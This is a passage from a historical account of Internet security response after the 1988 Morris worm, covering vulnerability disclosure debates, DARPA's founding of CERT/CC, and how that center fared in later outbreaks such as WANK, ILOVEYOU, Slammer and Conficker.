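The argument about the worm's code concerned flaws that Berkeley had already publicly described and fixed. A series of break-ins in November and December 1988 raised the harder question of whether to publish fixes. Intruders entered several sites, including the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation, a nonprofit research contractor, through a flaw in ftpd, the Unix program that transfers files between machines. Berkeley had sent out a patch for the flaw in October.

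GAO describes what follows a published fix as a race, because the fix points intruders to the flaw while system managers are still installing it. Neither site had ignored the patch:

- Mitre installed it on many of its computers, but not on the one that the intruders entered.
- Livermore installed it on its machines that ran Berkeley Unix. It could not fix its other machines, because their manufacturer had not supplied a patch and the laboratory did not have the source code.

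A Defense Department official thought the intruders had probably tried many machines until they found some without the patch. Once inside, they added new accounts and altered system programs so that they could return after the sites closed the original hole. A manager who installed the patch late could therefore believe the machine was safe while the intruders still had access. Officials told GAO the intruders had altered no other files and reached no classified systems. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and the sites involved said the intruders had been identified.

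The attackers in these break-ins exploited a flaw after Berkeley had published its repair, but GAO does not say how they learned about it. They may have studied the patch, heard about the flaw from someone else or found it themselves. If they already knew about it, publishing the patch protected the machines that received it and harmed nobody. GAO's warning is still sound, because comparing the old program with the repaired one is an obvious way to find a flaw.

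Mitre needed a better way to make sure a patch reached every machine, while Livermore needed its other manufacturer to have a patch ready when Berkeley published. If Berkeley had waited for that manufacturer, Berkeley's own users would have stayed exposed to anybody who already knew about the flaw. The main difficulty with a flaw in widely copied code is that the first company to publish a repair can endanger the customers of all the others, but waiting for the slowest company leaves everyone vulnerable.

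### CERT/CC's policy on disclosure

GAO thought a body representing all the Internet's users should set a policy on fixes, instead of leaving it to individual sites and networks. DARPA gave the new Computer Emergency Response Team the job of coordinating information about flaws and repairs, among other tasks. The team had no authority over manufacturers and could only make recommendations. Its first advisory, in December 1988, was about the flaw in ftpd.

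In its early years CERT/CC generally kept a flaw confidential until it could publish a repair or workaround with the advisory. This is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first and the public later. It kept customers out of Livermore's position if all the manufacturers finished their patches in time. But CERT/CC set no general deadline, so a manufacturer could leave a flaw unrepaired for months without its customers finding out.

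Administrators complained that advisories came too late and gave too little detail for them to test their own machines. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people could describe flaws in detail whether or not a repair existed. Some also posted exploits, which are programs that attack a flaw. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that intruders often already knew about the flaws and that publicity forced manufacturers to act. Opponents answered that posting an exploit made it available to many people who could never have written one. The MIT team had objected to releasing the worm's code for the same reason. A second list, called Full-Disclosure, opened in 2002.

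In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of normally publishing a flaw 45 days after the initial report, even if the manufacturers had no patch or workaround. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if, for example, fixing it required changing an established standard. CERT/CC kept the 45-day default into the 2020s.

Under a 45-day disclosure deadline, the early reports to Berkeley about sendmail's debugging option would have become public years before Morris used it. The deadline would also have ruled out holding a repair back for the next full system release. It might not have helped with fingerd, because a deadline cannot start until somebody records a report.

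Under the 2000 policy, CERT/CC declined to publish exploits because it thought they would help few people and harm many more.

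## How DARPA came to create the Computer Emergency Response Team

DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team on 6 December 1988, just under five weeks after Morris released the worm. Two DARPA staff members had proposed something similar on 8 November, and by mid-November the agency had agreed with an institute at Carnegie Mellon University to set it up. Meanwhile, Pentagon officials were planning a larger, nationwide center with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their papers are in the declassified Department of Defense file.

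### The review meeting of 8 November

The National Computer Security Center, which hosted the review meeting, reported that over 75 people came. The attendance list has about 70 names, roughly half of them with the Fort Meade address of the Center and its parent, the National Security Agency. Five people came from the FBI. Few of those attending had disassembled the worm, and only six came from universities: three from MIT, two from Berkeley, and Cliff Stoll from Harvard.

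The list includes no computer manufacturers. The closest to one was Mike Karels's group at Berkeley. GAO mentions a separate meeting on 2 December for Unix manufacturers and users, which NIST co-hosted.

After hearing from the sites, the attendees discussed a "government malicious code information network". The speakers included William Scherlis of DARPA, Stu Katzke of NIST and Larry Wheeler, a lieutenant colonel at the Pentagon. All three organizations were soon involved in plans for a response center. The attendees unanimously agreed on 11 recommendations.

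The first was a coordination center, which NIST and the National Security Agency would support jointly. Site managers had not known whom to tell about the worm, and the center would take their reports and give them solutions. It had to offer help around the clock, but the attendees thought someone with a beeper might be enough after office hours. They suggested it might grow into a national command center for government and private networks.

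They also wanted an emergency broadcast channel. In November people had sent out fixes over the same network the worm was using, and would have had no way to distribute them if that network had failed. The proposed channel was a bank of telephone lines attached to digital tape recorders, which would continuously play news about the network and transmit patches as data. Don Alvarez of MIT had stressed the importance of telephones in his presentation, warning that a cleanup would be much more difficult and dangerous if voice calls and data shared one network.

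Another proposal was a response team chosen in advance. The skills needed to analyze a worm depended on the operating system, and often only the manufacturer's staff had them. Berkeley had been lucky that its Unix workshop fell when it did in November, but a team arranged beforehand would not have to rely on luck.

The attendees acknowledged that an "old boy network" of computer scientists, not government personnel, had analyzed and eradicated the worm. They recommended maintaining technical relationships with these scientists, who were willing to help but whose support and trust the government would need. Within three days of the meeting, the Center damaged that trust by pressing Purdue into deleting its listing of the worm.

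The single government press contact was also meant to save time, because nearly every site had spent too much time answering reporters.

The other six recommendations covered procedures for fixes, a place to collect infection reports, law enforcement, training, backups and tools for analysis. The attendees worried that someone who wrote a fix might be legally liable if it caused harm, so they asked for a "good samaritan" exclusion. They argued for training partly because system operators had refused to believe that an intruder was in their machines during a German hacker's break-ins in 1986.

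The advice on backups was less convincing. The attendees thought that a routine full-disk backup would have been disastrous because it would have included the worm. But the worm normally deleted its files once it was running, and any files that a backup did preserve would not have started by themselves. The advice would make more sense for a virus that hides inside programs people use every day.

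Eichin and Rochlis, who both attended, doubted that the recommendations would be effective. One reason to share their doubt is that manufacturers were absent, and a response team would need manufacturers' source code and help with permanent repairs. Alvarez pointed out that most system managers did not know any government security professionals, so they could not include them in their informal network. He thought the two groups would have to mix much more before a nationally coordinated response was possible.

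Alvarez also gave a good reason for having a standing team. He worried about a two-stage attack, with the second stage arriving as the volunteers were disbanding, confident that they had won. A permanent center can keep watching when volunteers who have worked for two nights have to sleep and return to their jobs.

### The memo from Scherlis and Squires

Scherlis and his DARPA colleague Stephen Squires had already done some of the center's job themselves. For 72 hours they had answered calls about the worm and helped to coordinate the work at Berkeley and MIT, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988*, which is based partly on Scherlis's recollections. Afterward, both men agreed that they never wanted to do it again, but they expected more attacks.

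Scherlis and Squires set out a plan for DARPA's director on 8 November, the same day they attended the review meeting. In *Account of the 2 November 1988 internet virus* (1988), they recommended a National Computer Infection Action Team to serve the defense and research communities, which would start with the Internet.

They also called for more research on secure systems, but argued that a secure operating system would not be enough to stop a worm. Even if the core of the system met the government's highest security ratings, a worm could still spread through mistakes in programs outside the core, such as sendmail, though it could not damage protected data. If they were right, somebody would still have to respond to worms after operating systems improved.

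The team would coordinate the response to emergencies and encourage people to discuss prevention. It would also deal with rumors, a task prompted by the virus hoax of 13 May 1988, when a trusted contact could have told sites that there was no evidence of an attack. The November worm, by contrast, arrived without warning.

Scherlis and Squires proposed three levels:

- An Executive Group, with members of the rank of generals and admirals, would have enough authority and access for the team to act quickly.
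- An Action Group would provide day-to-day support inside the government.
- An Associates Group would consist of elite systems programmers from industry, government and research.

They called the associates the heart of the team. Appointment would be an honor for senior systems programmers, and a formal process would select a new group each year. Former associates would remain available for advice, but nobody would expect them to respond as fast.

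This was a clever way to make the informal network permanent. Prestige might attract people who would never take a government job, and each year's appointments would add to the list of experts who knew the team. But a formal selection of senior programmers could easily have missed some of the people who mattered in November, such as Peter Yee, Stan Zanarotti and Ted Ts'o, who were all students.

A small core staff would handle routine work and keep a database of experts and contacts. The team would have a well-known email address, a toll-free telephone number and two computers. One would be on the Internet. The other would connect only to the first, through a protected link, and members could dial in to it if the Internet was damaged or unavailable. The second computer would serve much the same purpose as the review meeting's telephone lines, but members could also use it to communicate with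 one another and check who had sent a message.

Scherlis and Squires recognized that a formal organization might make things worse. They wrote that "an informal open process" had defeated the worm quickly, and that any formal mechanism had to be "at least as efficient as the current process". They thought this would require clear communication, trust, a two-way flow of information and, above all, power for the best technical people to act.

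The test is sensible, but the existing process had handled some tasks much better than others. Volunteers understood most of the worm by Friday morning, and a government team would have struggled to do so faster. They were worse at distributing what they knew. Berkeley's first patch took about 12 hours to reach Los Alamos, so a center could have helped a great deal just by passing on messages. The Executive Group was the riskiest part of the plan by this standard, because requiring a programmer to get a general's approval before publishing a patch would have made the new process slower than the old one.

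### The after-action team and the choice of Carnegie Mellon

The Pentagon's after-action team met on 14 November. Diane Fountaine, a Pentagon director of information systems, chaired it. Its members included Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, and Patrick Gallagher, who ran the National Computer Security Center, so both agencies with proposals were represented. The team reviewed the DARPA memo and the Center's record of the 8 November meeting.

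The team concluded that the Defense Department had avoided a major catastrophe thanks to "the extraordinary efforts of a few talented people" and the nature of this particular worm. It recommended setting up a national coordination center as quickly as possible. The National Computer Security Center and NIST would design the center, with technical help from DARPA, and it would deal mainly with unclassified systems.

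The national center would have people on duty at all hours, whereas the review meeting might have accepted someone on call with a beeper. It could call in key staff and reach senior decision-makers. It would take reports, coordinate fixes and confirm who had written them, speak to the press, and keep an archive. The team suggested that an existing center for communications emergencies might take on the work. The proposed center resembled a command post more than the group Scherlis and Squires had in mind. It would have contacts among outside experts but no equivalent of their rotating associates.

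The after-action team also said the design should follow a prototype that the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon was starting for DARPA. Fields, Gallagher and two other members cleared the report by telephone on 18 November, so DARPA had evidently chosen the institute by then.

Claims Journal dates the choice to 14 November, when Fields ran into Larry Druffel, the head of the institute, and the two agreed to start the team in Pittsburgh. It describes this as a chance encounter, but Fields was a member of the after-action team that met the same day, so he already had good reason to be thinking about a response center.

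The article appeared more than 25 years later and is not reliable on every detail. According to it, calls about the worm reached DARPA at the end of the working day on 2 November, whereas Scherlis and Squires wrote at the time that the first reports from outside Cornell came at about 9 p.m. But the date of the agreement fits the after-action team's report. *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of computer security response teams (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), also describes the arrangement as "a handshake agreement". DARPA and the institute then wrote a charter, and Richard Pethia, a program manager at the institute, took charge.

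The institute was a convenient choice because DARPA already sponsored it as a federally funded research center to move new software technology into defense systems. Scherlis had worked at Carnegie Mellon before he joined DARPA. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) emphasized the institute's close ties to the Defense Department, industry and researchers, and argued that computer security was "primarily a software problem".

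Most of the experts who had defeated the worm worked outside the institute. Slayton and Clarke note that most of the people who ran the new center did not belong to the old boy network, so callers had to trust the institution instead of somebody they knew. Berkeley would have brought far more knowledge of the programs that the worm attacked, but the next emergency might involve a different operating system, and the center would then need outside experts anyway. DARPA itself argued that no single organization could keep enough expertise in-house. The institute was a reasonable place for a coordinator, provided that outside experts would help when asked.

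### The announcement and its date

DARPA moved faster than the rest of the Pentagon. Fountaine had the after-action papers ready for Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci by 21 November, and Carlucci's office stamped them as received on 5 December. DARPA announced its own team on 6 December. On 12 December, Deputy Secretary William Taft was still asking for someone to review the press release about the national center.

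In a letter dated 20 December, Carlucci asked the Secretary of Commerce, whose department included NIST, to help establish the national center quickly. In a similar letter to the Attorney General, he proposed that the Justice Department and the FBI help decide what investigative and legislative guidelines the center needed. DARPA's team had already been open for two weeks when he made these requests.

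Some of the dates in these accounts conflict:

- **The after-action meeting.** A draft of the letter to Commerce gives 15 November. The team's report and both final letters give 14 November, so somebody probably corrected the draft.
- **The founding of the team.** GAO says that DARPA established it in mid-November, which matches the agreement between Fields and Druffel. Other accounts use the date of the public announcement in December.
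- **The announcement.** Phrack, an online hacker magazine, reprinted the press release with its official number, 597-88, and the date 6 December. The copy that the team itself posted to Usenet in October 1989 has 13 December at the top.

The earlier date for the announcement, 6 December, is almost certainly right. Claims Journal also gives that date, as do Slayton and Clarke, and both sources report that the center received its first call that night. The later date may be when somebody at the institute received or typed up the release.

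### Two meanings of "prototype"

DARPA's announcement described a narrower service than the Pentagon's national center. The Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) would serve researchers who used the Internet. During an emergency, it would connect experts with affected users and government authorities. It would also help find and repair flaws and make people more aware of security. The coordination center would support this work, while the experts would come mainly from research laboratories and industry.

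DARPA and the Pentagon both called the team a prototype, but they seem to have meant different things. The after-action team wanted to use CERT as the model for one national center. In a draft press release, Pentagon officials described it as a prototype for systems "of broader scope" that the National Computer Security Center and NIST would develop. DARPA, however, expected other communities to copy it. Slayton and Clarke say CERT's charter already envisaged further teams, each serving a different network. DARPA gave the Center and NIST a leading role in coordinating their creation.

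The table compares these two plans with Scherlis and Squires's original proposal and with a policy body that GAO recommended in June 1989.

| Design | Who would run it | Whom it would serve | Main task | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Computer Infection Action Team | A small staff, with senior officials above it | Defense and research communities | Bringing in expert programmers | DARPA adapted it |
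| National coordination center | National Computer Security Center and NIST | Mainly users of unclassified systems across the country | Managing emergencies around the clock | Agencies set up separate teams |
| CERT | Software Engineering Institute | Researchers on the Internet | Connecting experts with people who needed help | DARPA built it |
| Internet security focal point | Agencies that paid for research networks | All Internet users | Setting security policy | The White House science office declined |

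Organizations copied DARPA's team instead of expanding it. The Department of Energy began setting up its own center at Livermore in February 1989. By June, according to GAO, NIST was holding meetings to develop a model for agencies that wanted to create response centers. According to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), the Defense Communications Agency also set up a center at SRI for MILNET after DARPA's team had started, because the network's users still had no central place to get security fixes.

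A separate team for each network made some sense, because each could know its own users and systems. But the worm had crossed from the ARPANET to MILNET within hours, and the teams would have had to coordinate to track it. A single national center would have avoided that problem, but it would have depended on cooperation between NIST, the National Security Agency and thousands of sites that neither agency controlled.

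### What DARPA kept from the proposals

DARPA kept the small staff and the reliance on outside experts, along with a looser form of the database of contacts. By June 1989 more than 100 specialists had agreed to be on call. Pethia's center also offered a contact point 24 hours a day, as participants in the review meeting had wanted. The team's responsibilities included responding to rumors of attacks, which the May hoax had shown to be necessary.

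DARPA gave more attention to flaws than Scherlis and Squires had. Scherlis and Squires's three functions were emergencies, rumors and prevention. The plan DARPA described to GAO included rumors in emergency response and made managing information about flaws and fixes a separate function. This was useful because a center that worked only during outbreaks would have had little to do between them. The new name was also broader, since an "emergency" could be a break-in or a flaw as well as an infection. The first call the center received, on the night of the announcement, was about an intruder.

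The founding announcement did not mention the three levels. DARPA planned to include senior decision-makers among the team's contacts, but it did not announce an Executive Group to oversee them or annual appointments for the associates. Dropping the upper levels probably made the team faster. The appointments were a greater loss, because they would have given the experts a formal connection to the team and a reason to stay involved.

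The announcement also left out the computer that would stay off the Internet and the telephone lines that would broadcast fixes. Other agencies partly filled this gap. By June 1989 NIST had set up a computer system that people could use to communicate if Internet mail failed, and the National Computer Security Center was providing one too. These systems could help people who already knew about them and could connect, but a recorded telephone message would have been easier for a part-time manager to use at 3 a.m.

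DARPA did not make the team the government's single voice to the press or promise that it would authenticate fixes, though the Pentagon's plan for the national center had included both. Authentication was the more serious omission, since people at Los Alamos and elsewhere had struggled to tell whose patches they could trust.

### GAO's call for a policy-making body

GAO supported the new response centers but thought they could not fix every problem the worm had exposed. DARPA's team could only make recommendations. Nobody was setting a common policy on fixes or making sure that the response teams worked together without duplicating one another's work.

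In June 1989, GAO recommended creating an interagency group as a focal point for Internet security. The group would include the federal agencies that paid for the Internet's research networks, and the President's Science Advisor would coordinate its creation through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. GAO chose that office because it was already leading plans for a faster National Research Network.

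The group would provide policy and direction for the whole Internet, support the response teams, and find ways to involve users and manufacturers. It was meant to complement DARPA's team and the other centers rather than replace them. GAO wanted it to become a permanent part of the new network's management.

The proposed group was a reasonable answer to the lack of coordination, but GAO did not explain how it would enforce its policies. The agencies could have attached security conditions to their funding or to connections with their own networks. They had less influence over universities' internal networks and private companies, and a manufacturer could still have taken a month to supply a patch. Tighter rules might also have reduced some of the flexibility that had helped the Internet grow.

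According to GAO's records, the White House office did not intend to follow the recommendation. Any action would depend on a bill to create a National Research and Education Network, which Congress had not yet acted on. GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented". DARPA's team continued to advise sites and manufacturers, which still decided for themselves whether to follow the advice.

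## How CERT/CC worked and how it fared in later incidents

In June 1989 the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon had a staff of five, who could call on the hundred or so outside specialists. GAO reported that the staff had no authority over anyone and knew they would have to earn people's confidence before anyone acted on their recommendations. DARPA paid for the center, and the staff expected to rely on its money for another three to five years, until Internet users valued the service enough to support it another way.

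The center had evidently signed up more than 100 specialists before it had worked out what to ask of them. DeHart (1989), who worked at the center, invited Unix users to an evening session at a Baltimore hotel on 14 June, where the staff would present "the concept of CERT Associates" for comment. The associates would be technical experts who volunteered to help when problems occurred. Scherlis and Squires had used the same name for their elite programmers, but DeHart's notice mentions no honors or yearly appointments.

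DeHart wrote that the center would supplement the ways "informally organized experts" already dealt with emergencies. It would answer calls at any hour, keep a secure store of information for team members and help people communicate during an emergency.

Accounts differ on whom the center served. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), says DARPA set it up only for the ARPANET and MILNET, and that its staff expected other networks to create their own teams. DeHart and GAO say it supported all research users of the Internet. They are probably right, because they were writing in 1989 and DeHart was describing his own employer's service. But Spafford's memory of what the staff expected fits DARPA's plan for a separate team in each community.

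### From a complaint to an advisory

In 1996 Pethia, who still managed the center, described its work to a Senate subcommittee. When an administrator in the early 1990s found an intruder on a workstation and called the hotline, the staff helped her work out how the intruder got in and how to close the hole. They also contacted other sites with the same problem and compared her report with earlier ones, because several similar break-ins often pointed to a flaw that nobody had recorded.

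When CERT/CC staff suspect a new flaw, they analyze it and tell the manufacturer. The manufacturer and other experts then look for a repair, or at least a workaround. The center publishes nothing before then unless there is a major threat.

The center issued advisories, its most prominent kind of warning, for only some flaws. Its criteria included the urgency of the problem, the damage intruders could do and whether a patch or workaround existed, according to a description of the center published by USENIX (1999), an association of Unix users. The center put less pressing matters into informal notes, and four to six times a year it summarized reported attacks. By the time Pethia testified, the center had issued 119 advisories, about 16 a year, and was sending them directly to more than 100,000 sites.

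CERT/CC updated or supplemented some advisories after publishing them. Pethia's list of titles includes a 1989 advisory about a hole in Ultrix, Digital's version of Unix, followed immediately by an update. Advisory 16 of 1993, about sendmail, has a supplement numbered 16a. Because the advisories were numbered and came from a single source, it was much easier to tell which fix replaced which than it had been with Keith Bostic's patches.

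The center's advisories also helped with forged or altered fixes, which had worried people in 1988 but weren't among the duties DARPA gave the team. In 1994 the center warned that somebody had hidden a Trojan horse in a widely distributed version of ftpd, the kind of tampering that Rick Spanbauer had feared. Another advisory that year dealt with checksums, short values computed from a file that change if the file is altered. Administrators could use them to check a program even if they couldn't read its code.

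The slowest step, waiting for a manufacturer to produce a repair, was still outside the center's control.

### What the incident counts measured

The center's workload grew quickly. The table's early figures come from *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* (CERT/CC, 1996), and its 2003 figures come from a reissue of that year's annual report (CERT/CC, 2017).

| Year | Incidents | Email messages | Hotline calls |
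|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 (from December) | 6 | 539 | Not counted |
| 1989 | 132 | 2,867 | Not counted |
| 1990 | 252 | 4,448 | Not counted |
| 1991 | 406 | 9,629 | Not counted |
| 1992 | 773 | 14,463 | 1,995 |
| 1993 | 1,334 | 21,267 | 2,282 |
| 1994 | 2,341 | 29,580 | 3,664 |
| 1995 | 2,412 | 32,084 | 3,428 |
| 2003 | 137,529 | 542,754 | More than 934 |

These figures are a poor measure of how dangerous the Internet was. One incident could involve a single site or thousands, and could last more than a year. The total rose by 75 percent in 1994 but by only 3 percent in 1995. CERT/CC thought the slower growth was partly good news, because other response teams were taking some of the reports, sites were handling repeat attacks themselves, and its own staff had become better at recognizing when several reports belonged to one large incident.

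The count then rose much faster, from 3,734 in 1998 to 52,658 in 2001. A member of the center's staff told Datamation that the latest increase came mainly from greater awareness of what counted as an incident. The center stopped publishing it after 2003, because automated attacks had become so common that the count meant very little.

The figures are more useful for showing how the center's work changed. It received about 22 messages per incident in 1989, 13 in 1995 and 4 in 2003. The ratio is rough because the messages include general questions, but a small staff could not have given each of the 137,529 incidents in 2003 as much attention as the center gave each of the 132 in 1989.

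### The WANK worm and the founding of FIRST

The center faced its first large worm on a network that was not its own. On 16 October 1989, the managers of NASA's Space Physics Analysis Network told CERT/CC that a worm was attacking their computers. It was also spreading on the Energy Department's network for physicists. Infected machines showed users a banner from "Worms Against Nuclear Killers" when they logged in, so people called the worm WANK. NASA was about to launch Galileo, a spacecraft that used plutonium to generate electricity, and protesters had tried to stop the launch.

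The WANK worm got into accounts whose password was the same as the account name, and it left a way back in. It ran only on Digital's VMS operating system and spread over Digital's own network protocols, so most of the Unix programmers who had fought Morris's worm would have been little help against it.

NASA's network staff led the response on their own machines, and Kevin Oberman, an engineer at Livermore, analyzed the WANK worm. He noticed that each new copy looked for a process whose name began with certain letters and quit if it found one. An administrator could therefore protect a machine by running a harmless program with such a name. WANK's author had not guarded against these decoys, whereas Spafford thought Morris had.

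CERT/CC published Oberman's analysis and his decoy as its fifth advisory on 17 October, the day after it heard about the worm. The advisory gave an expert's findings a wide audience within a day, under a name that administrators could recognize. In 1988 they had to hope that somebody would forward such a message. The advisory probably mattered more to other organizations with Digital networks than to NASA and the Energy Department, whose own people were already working on the problem.

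The WANK worm was a fairly mild test. *Emergency Response Teams*, an appendix to the study *Computers at Risk* (National Academies Press, 1991), warned that none of the new teams had yet faced an emergency on the scale of the 1988 worm.

The WANK incident showed that several teams could now be working on the same worm. The Energy Department's new team at Livermore, the Computer Incident Advisory Capability, served more than 100,000 computers at over 70 sites and had issued its own warning about WANK. In 1990 the response teams formed an association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). According to FIRST's own history, WANK was the incident that showed the need for better communication between teams.

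According to Pethia, DARPA and NIST started FIRST because no single organization could serve every kind of user. Each member served its own community, where people knew and trusted it. Members passed on each other's alerts and worked together on incidents that affected more than one community. By 1996, more than 50 organizations from government, industry and universities had joined, and FIRST has since grown to several hundred teams around the world.

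This was a sensible way to deal with the fragmentation that DARPA's design had made likely. A team in one country could reach its counterpart in another without searching for a telephone number in the middle of the night. But FIRST had no authority over its members, and an alert sent from team to team was useful only if the last team to receive it passed it on to the people running the machines.

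### ILOVEYOU

That last step went badly on 4 May 2000, when an email with the subject "ILOVEYOU" spread around the world in a working day. Opening its attachment overwrote picture and music files and mailed the attachment to everyone in the recipient's Microsoft Outlook address books. Because a person had to open it, it was not strictly a worm.

Two weeks later, Brock told a Senate subcommittee how the warning had travelled (Brock, 2000, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*). He had directed GAO's study of the Morris worm 11 years earlier. All times are Eastern.

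| Time on 4 May | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:00 a.m. | An information-sharing center run by the financial industry alerted its members |
| 5:45 a.m. | Somebody in private industry told the National Infrastructure Protection Center, a warning center at the FBI |
| 6:40 a.m. | One of the armed services told the Pentagon's network defense task force |
| About 7:40 a.m. | The FBI center told CERT/CC and FedCIRC, the response center for civilian federal agencies |
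| 8:00 a.m. | FedCIRC began calling and faxing agencies |
| 10:50 a.m. | CERT/CC told the press that it had received more than 150 reports |
| 11:04 a.m. | The FBI center posted a short alert on its website |
| 10:00 p.m. | The FBI center's website offered advice on dealing with the program |

Most agencies had already found out for themselves. Of the 20 that Brock's staff spoke to, 12 first heard from their own users, three from vendors, two from the news and one from colleagues in Europe. Only two first heard from FedCIRC. Seven avoided widespread infection, mostly because they did not use Outlook.

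In 1988 people had not known whom to tell. By 2000 they could report to several centers, but the warning slowed down as it passed between them. The FBI center spent two hours trying to confirm the first report. It had reason to check, since antivirus companies were finding 20 to 30 new viruses a day, most of them harmless, and people soon ignore an official center that raises an alarm over each one. Peter Yee could post a warning in 1988 without worrying about that, because he did not expect to post another the next day. The financial industry's center was much faster than the government's, perhaps because it had few members and their systems were similar.

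CERT/CC gave little early warning. By 6 p.m. it had received more than 400 direct reports involving over 420,000 hosts, which gave a good picture of the outbreak's size, but most of the damage was already done. Brock criticized the federal warning system more than CERT/CC, which did not hear from the FBI center until about 7:40.

Some mistakes from 1988 also recurred. Agencies that blocked every message containing "ILOVEYOU" also blocked warnings about it, much as sites in 1988 had missed Berkeley's fixes by switching off mail. NASA lost its email and had rarely tested its backup channels. The Pentagon's task force had no way to hold a conference call, so it telephoned each part of the department separately. The Customs Service received an early warning from an Air Force response team but did not share it with the rest of the Treasury.

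### Slammer

ILOVEYOU left a few hours in which a better-organized warning might have helped, but Slammer, released on 25 January 2003, left almost no time for one. The worm attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software and fitted into a single packet of data. David Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes, the worm had reached about 90 percent of the machines it could infect.

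No person could have read a report, checked it and published a warning in that time. The Berkeley group, the quickest in 1988, took about an hour and a half to understand how the worm was getting into their machines. On the day of the Slammer outbreak, people could only limit the congestion. The worm's packets all went to one numbered port that few people needed to reach from outside, so network operators could block that port. They learned which port to block largely from one another and from public mailing lists, including a Bugtraq message posted within two hours of the outbreak.

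CERT/CC published its advice on Slammer the same day, but the advisory it had issued six months earlier, in July 2002, was more useful. CERT/CC notes that this advisory covered serious flaws in the same software, including the one Slammer later used. When a worm spreads this fast, emergency responders can do little more than clean up, so a standing team has to do its most valuable work before the worm appears.

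Spafford also warned that a worm attacking routers and power systems could disable the channels people needed to fight it. In 1988, people whose computers went down often lost their telephone lists as well as their email. By 2003, many were starting to make calls over the Internet. Don Alvarez had given much the same warning at the review meeting 15 years earlier.

### The Conficker Working Group

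In November 2008, 20 years after the Morris worm, a worm called Conficker began to spread among Windows computers, and it eventually infected millions. Each copy regularly checked for new instructions at Internet addresses that it calculated from the date. Conficker's author could calculate the same addresses in advance, register one and wait for the infected machines to connect.

Researchers who had analyzed the worm could calculate the addresses too. The early versions produced 250 a day, few enough for a small group to register them first. The people in this group knew each other or had friends in common, and by February 2009 they had become a coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group. It included Microsoft, antivirus companies, university researchers, Shadowserver Foundation volunteers and several organizations that manage Internet addresses.

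The author responded with a version that, from 1 April 2009, chose from 50,000 new addresses a day under more than 100 national and other domains. Each copy tried 500 of them, or 1 percent. If the author registered one address, an average of 10,000 out of every million infected machines would contact it that day. The group therefore had to block nearly all the addresses every day, with help from registries in countries where it often knew nobody.

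It largely succeeded. But copies of the new version could also pass programs directly to one another, and in April the author updated some of them this way. The group had no comparable way to clean the infected machines, and millions stayed infected for years.

Neither CERT/CC nor the government led this work. The Department of Homeland Security's response team released a tool for detecting Conficker at the end of March, more than four months after the worm appeared. The working group later reviewed its own performance with funding from the department, and its members said the government had contributed very little. The group most needed people who could get an address blocked in Chile or Cameroon the same day, while CERT/CC had built up skills in analyzing flaws and working with software makers.

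A coalition of volunteers again did the work, but they had advantages that the 1988 volunteers lacked. Many had full-time jobs in computer security, and their employers let them work on Conficker for months. They had tools for tracking infections and knew colleagues at dozens of companies. Standing organizations had helped create this community, though they did not always direct it.

The outcome also supports Spafford's 2003 argument that the 1988 worm had shown that many people working together in different places did better than a single expert center, and that an American center was a poor fit for an international network. This is a fair criticism of relying on CERT/CC alone, but it is less fair to DARPA's design, which had always assumed many teams and outside experts.

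### Criticism of the center

The most obvious criticism of CERT/CC was that it could not compel anyone to act. The center's defenders replied that people trusted it for this reason. CERT/CC says that organizations reported break-ins to it because it kept their names confidential, and that its place at a university helped it stay neutral among competing companies and government agencies. If the center had been able to fine a company for poor security, the company would have had good reason not to report a break-in.

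The events of May 2000 give this argument some indirect support. The financial industry's center, which had no enforcement role, alerted its members almost three hours before anyone told the warning center at the FBI. But the financial center also had a narrower job, so the comparison proves little. Pethia told the Senate that CERT/CC's staff notified and worked with the police, so CERT/CC was not completely separate from law enforcement either.

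The argument is strongest for victims, who can easily keep quiet. It is weaker for manufacturers, because the center usually learned about flaws in their products from others. It also supports keeping enforcement out of the response team, but not doing without enforcement altogether. Without the policy body that GAO had wanted, CERT/CC had to rely on persuasion and, from 2000, on its 45-day deadline.

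Spafford's main complaint was that CERT/CC was slow. He wrote that it announced flaws "weeks or months after mailing list announcements, if at all", and that it seemed to have played little part in the response to several recent worms. CERT/CC's own figures for 2003 lend some support to "if at all". It received 3,784 reports of flaws that year and published 28 advisories and 255 vulnerability notes, or about one publication for every 13 reports. Some of the unpublished reports must have been duplicates or mistakes, but probably not all of them.

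The center did better than Spafford allowed on the flaws behind the largest outbreaks. It warned about the database flaws six months before Slammer. It also published an advisory on flaws in another part of Windows two weeks before it began to see widespread attacks on them in the summer of 2003. Spafford also took the many break-ins through flaws that had long had fixes as a sign that notices were not reaching enough people. He may be right, but a site can also get the notice and still miss a machine, as Mitre did.

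The center's secrecy caused a different kind of resentment. Pethia defended it by arguing that publishing a flaw before there was a repair would help intruders more than system administrators. Intruders shared what they knew, wrote tools for one another and held conferences, while administrators were often too busy to keep up with the news, let alone write a patch. Supporters of full disclosure argued that intruders already knew about the flaws.

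Telling some people earlier than others was harder to justify. Spafford noted that paying customers might get faster announcements than the general public. In 2001 the center had helped found the Internet Security Alliance, whose members paid for early access to the center's warnings. This arrangement brought in non-government money but weakened the center's claim to serve everyone equally.

The most fundamental criticism of CERT/CC was that it could help repair individual flaws without making new products any safer. Pethia himself told the Senate that there was "no evidence of improvement" in the security features of most products. The center had received an average of 35 reports of new flaws a quarter in 1995, and 65 and 92 in the two most recent quarters at the time. He blamed manufacturers' hurry to get products to market and thought they would not change until customers demanded it.

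Seven years later Spafford found much the same. More than a quarter of newly reported flaws were buffer overflows, the type of mistake that had let Morris's worm in through fingerd. One of the latest was in sendmail. Manufacturers had once left sendmail's debugging option on to avoid complaints and calls for help, and Windows came with services switched on that most people did not need for roughly the same reason.

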